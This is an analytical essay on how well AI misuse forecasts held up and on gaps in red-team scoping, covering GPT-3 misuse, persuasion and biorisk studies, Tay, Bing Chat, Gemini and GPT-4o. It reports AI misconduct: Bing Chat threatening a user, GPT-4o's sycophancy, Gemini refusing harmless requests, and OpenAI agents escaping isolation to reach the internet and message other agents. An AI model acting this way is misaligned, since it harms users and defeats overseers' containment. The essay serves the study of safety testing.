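In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out 19 scenarios: eight attacks on computer systems, five physical attacks and six political ones. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The table covers most of the scenarios, merging some similar ones:

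| Prediction | Did it happen by late 2026? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams tailored to the victim, perhaps with a faked face in a video chat | Yes | In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues |
| Hacking software that picks targets and adapts to defences | Yes | In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations |
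| Criminals automating extortion and estimating what victims can pay | Yes | In 2025 a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organizations and to help set the ransoms |
| Realistic fake video and audio of leaders | Yes | In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire got calls in a cloned voice of President Biden telling them not to vote in a primary |
| Governments automating surveillance to suppress dissent | Yes, but it had already begun | Police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using such a system by 2018 |
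| Copying a company's model by sending it questions | Partly | Developers train models on a rival's answers, which copies abilities but does not recover the model's parameters |
| Swamping information channels with noise | Partly | Machine-written stories made a magazine close its submissions page, but the senders wanted to get published |
| Small groups attacking with autonomous drones or robots | Mostly not | Armed groups fly explosive drones, but usually with a human pilot |
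| Personalized messages that change how people vote | Unproven | Chatbots change voters' minds in experiments, with little sign of this in real elections |

Five of the nine predictions came true and two came partly true, a good record for a list written before GPT-2. Several entries named a mechanism as well as a harm. But Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", so nobody can check whether they were overconfident. They also acknowledged that some scenarios were already happening on a small scale. The Xinjiang entry needed little foresight, because Human Rights Watch described the system in the same month the report came out.

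The five-year horizon ended in early 2023. Of the five clearest successes, surveillance came before the list, and the table's cases of fraud, hacking and extortion came after the horizon had passed. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI even sooner, within 12 months. Criminals may have done so unnoticed, but the first well-documented case of AI doing most of the work in a large hacking campaign came about eight years later.

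The list's treatment of deepfakes shows that a forecaster can spot a technology but misjudge whom it will mainly harm. Brundage and colleagues were still writing when face-swapped sexual videos began to spread in late 2017, and they discussed the videos mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. These videos were already harming the women in them, whether or not people stopped trusting video evidence.

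People have also found uses that the 19 scenarios did not include. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups use AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen impersonation, but of people the victim already knew. They did mention another of the institute's examples, extremist groups using AI to recruit, when discussing targeted messages.

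### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly fluent prose, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

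From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers send requests to a copy of its next model, GPT-3, on OpenAI's computers, but did not give them the model itself. OpenAI could therefore see what people were doing with GPT-3 and cut off their access, which it could not do with GPT-2 after publishing it.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares what the company had expected with what it saw over nearly two years. Its first-named author, Miles Brundage, was also the lead author of the 2018 report. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to change public opinion, and had designed its rules and detection methods around risks such as misleading political content. But the hundreds of actors it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and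 role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI said that it had not anticipated some of these uses and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common, but it did not say which were which. Spam had been on its list since 2019, so with the medical adverts it seems to have listed the right kind of misuse but ranked it wrongly. Racist role-play is harder to classify because "abusive content" covers it only loosely.

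The mistaken ranking led OpenAI to build the wrong safeguard. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, so OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to do the same and limited the length of the model's output. After a pilot study of longer outputs, it concluded that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules.

For example, suppose the limit is 200 words. A propagandist who wants a 1,000-word article can ask for it in five parts and join them together. The limit doesn't affect a seller of fake diabetes pills who needs only a 40-word advert, or someone who role-plays a racist fantasy in short messages. It mostly stops honest customers, such as a company that wants to summarize long reports in one go. OpenAI was testing long outputs with only a small number of customers, so the others had to wait for a feature that was probably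 no more dangerous than the short outputs they already had.

OpenAI then changed its mind and came to believe that short posts that spread or boost misleading content could be more dangerous than long articles.

These cases are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's ranking was wrong. It had set up its detection to look for political content, which should have made influence operations over-represented among the cases it caught, yet it still found many other kinds of misuse. But OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share were running influence operations. A count of actors also ignores severity, and one state campaign might do more damage than 200 pill sellers. State operators may also be better at hiding.

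OpenAI had also made an earlier mistake about what GPT-3 was for. It wrote that it had first regarded the model as an internal research artifact and had not filtered toxic text out of the training data as aggressively as it might have. When it decided to sell access, it had already trained the model on that text. A forecast made at the proposal stage depends on the intended users, who in this case changed after training.

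### Disinformation in 2026

The influence operations that OpenAI had worried about in 2019 appeared, though not quite in the expected form. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-point severity scale. These were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

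The Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But much of the centre's published work was original research by its staff, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Few people in 2019 would have predicted that propagandists would use a language model mostly for internal reports.

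The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention. This counts somewhat against OpenAI's revised view that short posts were the greater danger. Short comments remain popular with propagandists, though. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

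So the forecast that states would use language models for propaganda was correct. Experiments on persuasion give conflicting impressions of whether the models make propaganda more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's views more than expert human persuaders did. In the studies with a follow-up, AI's effect was 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

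Everyone in those studies had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a scenario closer to what people fear from a dishonest company. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

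Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy while asking a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, so it had few chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that studies of open conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation.

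If 10 million voters used the covert chatbot, a 1-point change would move about 100,000 of them, which could decide a close election. The experiment also covered only one policy and did not test fake articles or forged documents. Still, the results fit the argument in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but has had no clear effect on real politics. Brundage and colleagues expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. The evidence so far suggests the opposite for politics, though they may well have been right about fraud.

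### Biological risk

Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI would gain particular dangerous abilities. The most detailed attempt comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, in the winter of 2024–25. The researchers asked both groups how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how 13 possible advances in AI would change that probability.

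In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. When the researchers tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years.

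Their risk estimates will be much harder to check against events. If the true risk is 0.3%, the chance of getting through a year without such an epidemic is 99.7%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 98.5%. A year without an epidemic is only about 1.2% more likely under the lower estimate, so it would take roughly 250 such years in a row to favour that estimate by 20 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come only after the harm had begun. For rare catastrophes, forecasters can realistically be scored only on their predictions of the steps that lead up to them.

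One of those steps has since gone the other way. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in 2025 to see whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks relevant to making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that scientists use as a tool. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results:

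| Group | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about 5 successes among 76 people without language models and 4 among 77 with them. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but 4 is far below the 21 or so successes that the median forecaster expected. The virologists made the worst predictions, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

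The two results are compatible because a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a written description long before it can help a beginner who has contaminated a dish and doesn't know it. Forecasters underestimated the model's knowledge and overestimated how much a novice could do with it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate with language models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Since forecasters underestimated models on virology questions, those figures could easily be too low.

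### Eighteen months of forecasts

The biology experts' errors in predicting dates were typical. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

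Todd also scored his own predictions. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most of the panel he had joined. Models passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
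| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

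Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model that rises from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and the equivalent rise from 10% would take it to 20%. Someone who expects another gain of two points will predict 12%. Even a good scaling law can't prevent this mistake, because it predicts loss, not test scores.

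Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests models on computer security and is therefore more relevant to misuse.

Todd and most other forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve, but they were right that AI would not have had large effects on economic output or employment by now. Company leaders' scores should also be interpreted with some care, because leaders know about their unreleased models and can influence when those models come out.

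### Wrong order and late dates

OpenAI put the wrong misuse at the top of its list, and the virology and mathematics forecasters gave dates that were far too late. A team can make either mistake without the other. Even if OpenAI had known exactly when GPT-3 would be ready, it would still have designed its length limit with the wrong people in mind.

The ranking error probably came from imagining a state adversary with a political goal, when most people who misuse a cheap tool want money or amusement. Developers who write risk lists still neglect fraud and manipulation. A better threat list would help, and so would checking random samples of all use, because a team that searches only for political content will mostly find that. A safeguard built for one kind of attacker should also be easy to remove when a different kind appears.

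A proposal can allow for the timing error by tying safeguards to a test result instead of a date. Suppose a three-year project plans to add biological safeguards in 2030, when experts expect models to become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous in the project's first year, the safeguards will come too late. The team could instead promise to run a named test on every new version and add the safeguards as soon as one passes. A test can also trigger safeguards too early. The Virology Capabilities Test would have triggered them in April 2025, even though the laboratory trial that year found no measurable benefit for novices. Early safeguards cost some money and frustrate some biologists, but those drawbacks are acceptable when the alternative is adding safeguards after an epidemic.

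Harm does not always follow quickly once a model has a dangerous ability. In 2018, specialists expected criminals to adopt AI sooner than they visibly did. Political persuasion by AI has worked in experiments for years without an obvious effect on elections. A forecast should therefore give separate dates for when a model will gain an ability, when people will start to misuse it, and when the misuse will do serious damage.

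### Whether the warnings worked

Defenders of the early forecasts can argue that people prevented some harms by acting on the warnings. Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying whether companies could let customers use a model without handing it over, and two years later OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way. If OpenAI had published the model, it could not have stopped the hundreds of actors it caught. Its reviews of customers' plans may also have deterred propagandists from applying, which would make the disinformation forecast look less accurate than it was.

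This is plausible for GPT-3 but less so for GPT-2. After November 2019 anyone could download the full GPT-2 model and use it without supervision, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth using for propaganda, in which case the warning about that model was a false alarm. OpenAI's delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but it can't explain why so little happened after it ended.

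Experiments show that companies can act on a warning about AI persuasion with safeguards that reduce it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. When the researchers told models to argue for the theory and allowed them to lie, belief in it rose. Telling the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced the effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested.

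But safeguards don't explain the two most reassuring results, in which the harm was smaller than many feared. Velez and colleagues built their chatbot to persuade people covertly, and it still moved opinion by only a point. Active Site removed the biological safeguards from some of its models, and the novices who used them did no better than the others.

The only evidence on how safeguards would affect the risk of an actual epidemic is another forecast. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. This is a good argument for adopting both,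 but the estimate comes from the same people whose forecast for the virology test was wrong by at least five years.

The reply can't explain the late dates, since no warning made models better at virology or mathematics. For misuse, companies could provide much better evidence than they have so far. In 2022 OpenAI said it was looking into publishing statistics on safety incidents. If it published the applications it had refused and the misuse attempts it had blocked, sorted by purpose and year, researchers could compare them with misuse of downloadable models of similar ability. If a type of misuse was common with the downloadable models but rare among OpenAI's customers, the warnings may well have helped to prevent it.

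## Red-team scoping and the harms that testing missed

OpenAI expected propagandists to be the main abusers of GPT-3 and designed its safeguards around them. Expectations also shape the red-team scope, the plan of what testers will try, because a company makes many of the choices before anyone has seen how the model behaves. It has to choose the harms and users to consider, the testers, their hours and the length of their conversations.

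### How a company sets the scope

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains that the company started with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest, tested those and adjusted as it went. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, so the first hypothesis had to come mostly from problems with earlier models and from fields where people were starting to use AI.

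OpenAI chose more than 50 people with experience in areas such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education to test GPT-4. Experts tend to find problems in their own field. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent, which a team without a chemist might never have tried. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

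For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can talk aloud, the company recruited more widely. The table shows some of the choices in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and what each could miss:

| Choice | What OpenAI decided | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | More than 100 people with backgrounds in 29 countries | Users in a mental health crisis |
| Period | Early March to late June 2024 | Habits that take a year to form |
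| Harms | A long list, with most attention to the new voice features | New problems in written chat |
| Conversations | Single exchanges at first, longer ones in later phases | Effects that build up over weeks |

A company can correct some scoping mistakes during testing. OpenAI used 10 testers in the first phase and 65 in each of the last two, so it could have added specialists after seeing early results. But extending the testing from four months to a year would have been much harder.

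When a team scopes its tests, the users it imagines matter as much as the harms it lists. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm done by malicious users. These tests can show whether a model will help someone plan a poisoning, but they reveal little about how it treats a lonely person who wants to be told they are right.

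Testers also spend far less time using a model than the public does. Suppose 100 testers spend 40 hours each on a model, or 4,000 hours in total. If 500 million people then use it for five minutes a week, their combined use will pass 4,000 hours in about a minute.

### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

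(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a series of tests would produce no failures less than one time in 20. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them used it once a week, 3 failures in 10,000 would mean 150,000 failures a week. At ten uses each, it would mean 1.5 million. The table assumes one use each:

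| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 2.9 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 710,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15,000 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | 1,000 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate could be zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, and it would then fail about 50,000 times a week.

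The first two rows are the sizes of real test sets. Kaur (2026) examined eight such sets in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and concluded that they are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

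Many sets are also weaker than their size suggests, because their writers produce dozens of versions of the same request. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests under Kaur's rough correction. This raises the upper bound from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert has a 90% chance of making an unsafe model misbehave and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If the expert fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Learning as much about a harm that occurs in 0.1% of uses would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. However, if an expert sends 100 messages and learns from each reply, they count as a single test. The company also has to measure the expert's success rate on a model known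 to have the fault, which few companies report doing.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The 3/n rule assumes the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, since the sets imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. The prompts may closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

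Testing only short conversations can badly understate how often a chatbot fails. Suppose a chatbot never misbehaves in short conversations but does so in 5% of those with more than 15 questions. Testers run 10,000 short conversations, see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If 2% of real conversations are long, the true rate is 0.1%, more than three times the reported bound. Running another 90,000 short conversations would lower the bound without changing the true rate.

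### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote two days later that the company had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. The company also had reassuring experience in China, where about 40 million people used a similar chatbot called XiaoIce.

Users of the message board 4chan then organized an attack. Tay's "repeat after me" option made it easy to get the chatbot to post offensive text, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas case study. Tay also learned from what people told it. When someone asked an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais, Tay replied about Hitler, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's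 *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 a minute, far more than a few employees could check by hand.

Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this one. Tay fits better under "missed by the team though known to others" than under harms foreseen in kind but not in mechanism, because other people already knew the mechanism. In February 2015 the website Gawker had tricked an automatic Coca-Cola account, which turned people's tweets into cheerful pictures, into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*. A tester who had read about the prank could have tried the same trick on Tay in a few minutes.

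### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had tested earlier versions in India and worked with OpenAI on red teaming. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told the Associated Press that the company had held the technology back because it made too many factual errors. This was a sensible concern for a search engine, where a typical user asks a question or two and leaves.

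Some users talked to Microsoft's chatbot for hours. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. After the first week, Microsoft said that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. The company limited users to five questions a session, then gradually relaxed the limit.

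Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Testers could have discovered the effect of long sessions there, though perhaps not some of the odder replies. Ten people paid to chat for two hours each would probably have found that effect. Microsoft reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a million conversations would include about 10,000 of that length.

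In November 2022, someone in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the test version of Bing Chat was rude and hostile, and included examples. No public evidence shows that the Bing team read the complaint. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to take more time because the chatbot could give inaccurate or strange answers, but that warning was general enough to apply to almost any chatbot. On this record, Bing Chat also belongs under "missed by the team though known to others". If an internal email about the forum complaint came to light, the case would move to "foreseen and set aside".

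### Gemini's images of people

Image generators have often reproduced stereotypes, for example by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and it did not begin to restore the feature until August.

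Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave two causes, both of which came from measures meant to prevent other harms. The tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

Google foresaw that Gemini could misrepresent groups of people, but not that its own remedy for this would do so. A test of the remedy alone could easily miss the problem. Suppose testers ask for 1,000 pictures each of doctors, teachers and engineers, and every set shows a good range of people. The remedy would pass, even though nobody had checked how it handles pictures of people who lived before 1950.

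The scope should therefore include cases where a safeguard ought to do nothing. XSTest, published in 2023 and one of the eight sets Kaur examined, already tested for Gemini's other fault. It contains 250 safe requests that a model should answer but might refuse. A team can plan such tests at the proposal stage because it usually knows which safeguards it intends to add.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

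The best-documented of these failures is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites user reports that it praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

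The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

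The update then went through the usual checks:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |
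| Safety tests | No reported failure | The tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Users often like flattery |

The last row is the most instructive because OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A model that has learned to please its users will do well in such a trial because of that fault. Testing with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

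Managers had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' vague unease, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call", though the mistake may look more obvious now than it did then. Nobody outside the company knows how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off when it turns out to be fine. If they feel this about every update, the feeling is weak evidence. By the standard used for hazard lists, "slightly off" would not count as a hit, because it names neither a harm nor a mechanism.

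The lack of a sycophancy test is much harder to excuse. In a footnote to the 2023 GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI had noted that sycophancy can get worse as models grow. Its published rules for its models' behaviour prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Georgetown Law also points to two public sets of test questions about sycophancy that OpenAI could have used. The team had therefore foreseen this harm but went ahead without testing for it.

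In its August 2024 GPT-4o System Card, OpenAI reported that some early users talked to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign but needed study over longer periods. It warned that a model that remembers details about its users could create "over-reliance and dependence", and said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

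OpenAI did begin research on the subject, but when the April update came up for release eight months later, that research was not yet part of the release process. The company explained that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. The 2024 warning also appeared in a discussion of voice, while the update's flattery was just as much a problem in writing. A team can therefore identify a hazard correctly, assign researchers to study it, and still release a product without checking for it.

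More hours of testing might not have exposed the sycophancy, because testers who had not been told to look for it might have spent the extra time on something else. Georgetown Law cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, which is worrying for other reasons if true.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to test some updates with volunteers first. These changes address the right faults, but in July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

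### Reviews before release and before training

OpenAI's process had become much stricter by late 2026, mainly because one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages in detail. During research, the company trains and tests a model without internet access. Staff then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet and to OpenAI's own code and messages. Finally, the company releases it to the public.

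Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a review of both the model and its safeguards. An internal safety group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees them. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or hold back the release.

Limited use by staff can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods by itself. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and later restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

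All of these reviews concern a model that already exists. The rule closest to requiring a hazard review before training is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing" any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because such arguments are harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

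According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines cover both starting and continuing a training run. The training team writes the safety case, and another staff member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review both, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that the company had begun to apply the guidelines.

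The individual veto is an improvement on the GPT-4o decision, in which a few uneasy testers had no veto. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company. Reinforcement learning also comes after pretraining, so the team already has a model to examine. The guidelines therefore don't require anyone to review the hazards of a project that exists only as a proposal.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and gathered more evidence. The decision followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's next model might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk, so it drew on evidence that a new project would lack.

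OpenAI's other rules apply even later. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches "Critical", the highest level of dangerous ability. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, covers released models and some that OpenAI uses internally. Other large developers also mostly tie their published checks to tests of a trained model.

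The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, has a similar gap because it does not make training wait for a review of the model's hazards. Signatories must have a general framework for handling severe risks, run lighter tests at set points during development, and complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. A company may have to tell the European Commission about a very large model before training starts, because it can calculate the computing power in advance.

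A review before training could still be useful, because some hazards are in the equipment and not in the model. In the July incident, according to 日本時事新聞, the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for other agents they were supposed to be isolated from. In September an agent in training got messages out through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Both routes existed before the agents found them. An STPA team with a diagram of the network could have looked for ways out without knowing anything about the model, though the right service is easier to pick out in hindsight.

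### Registering the tests in advance

Kaur proposes that companies register their safety tests before they decide on a release, as drug companies register clinical trials. A company would state which harms it will test for, how rare a failure the tests must detect, how it will choose the prompts, and which results would stop the release. It could not quietly drop a category of harm with bad results or decide afterwards that good user ratings outweigh a warning.

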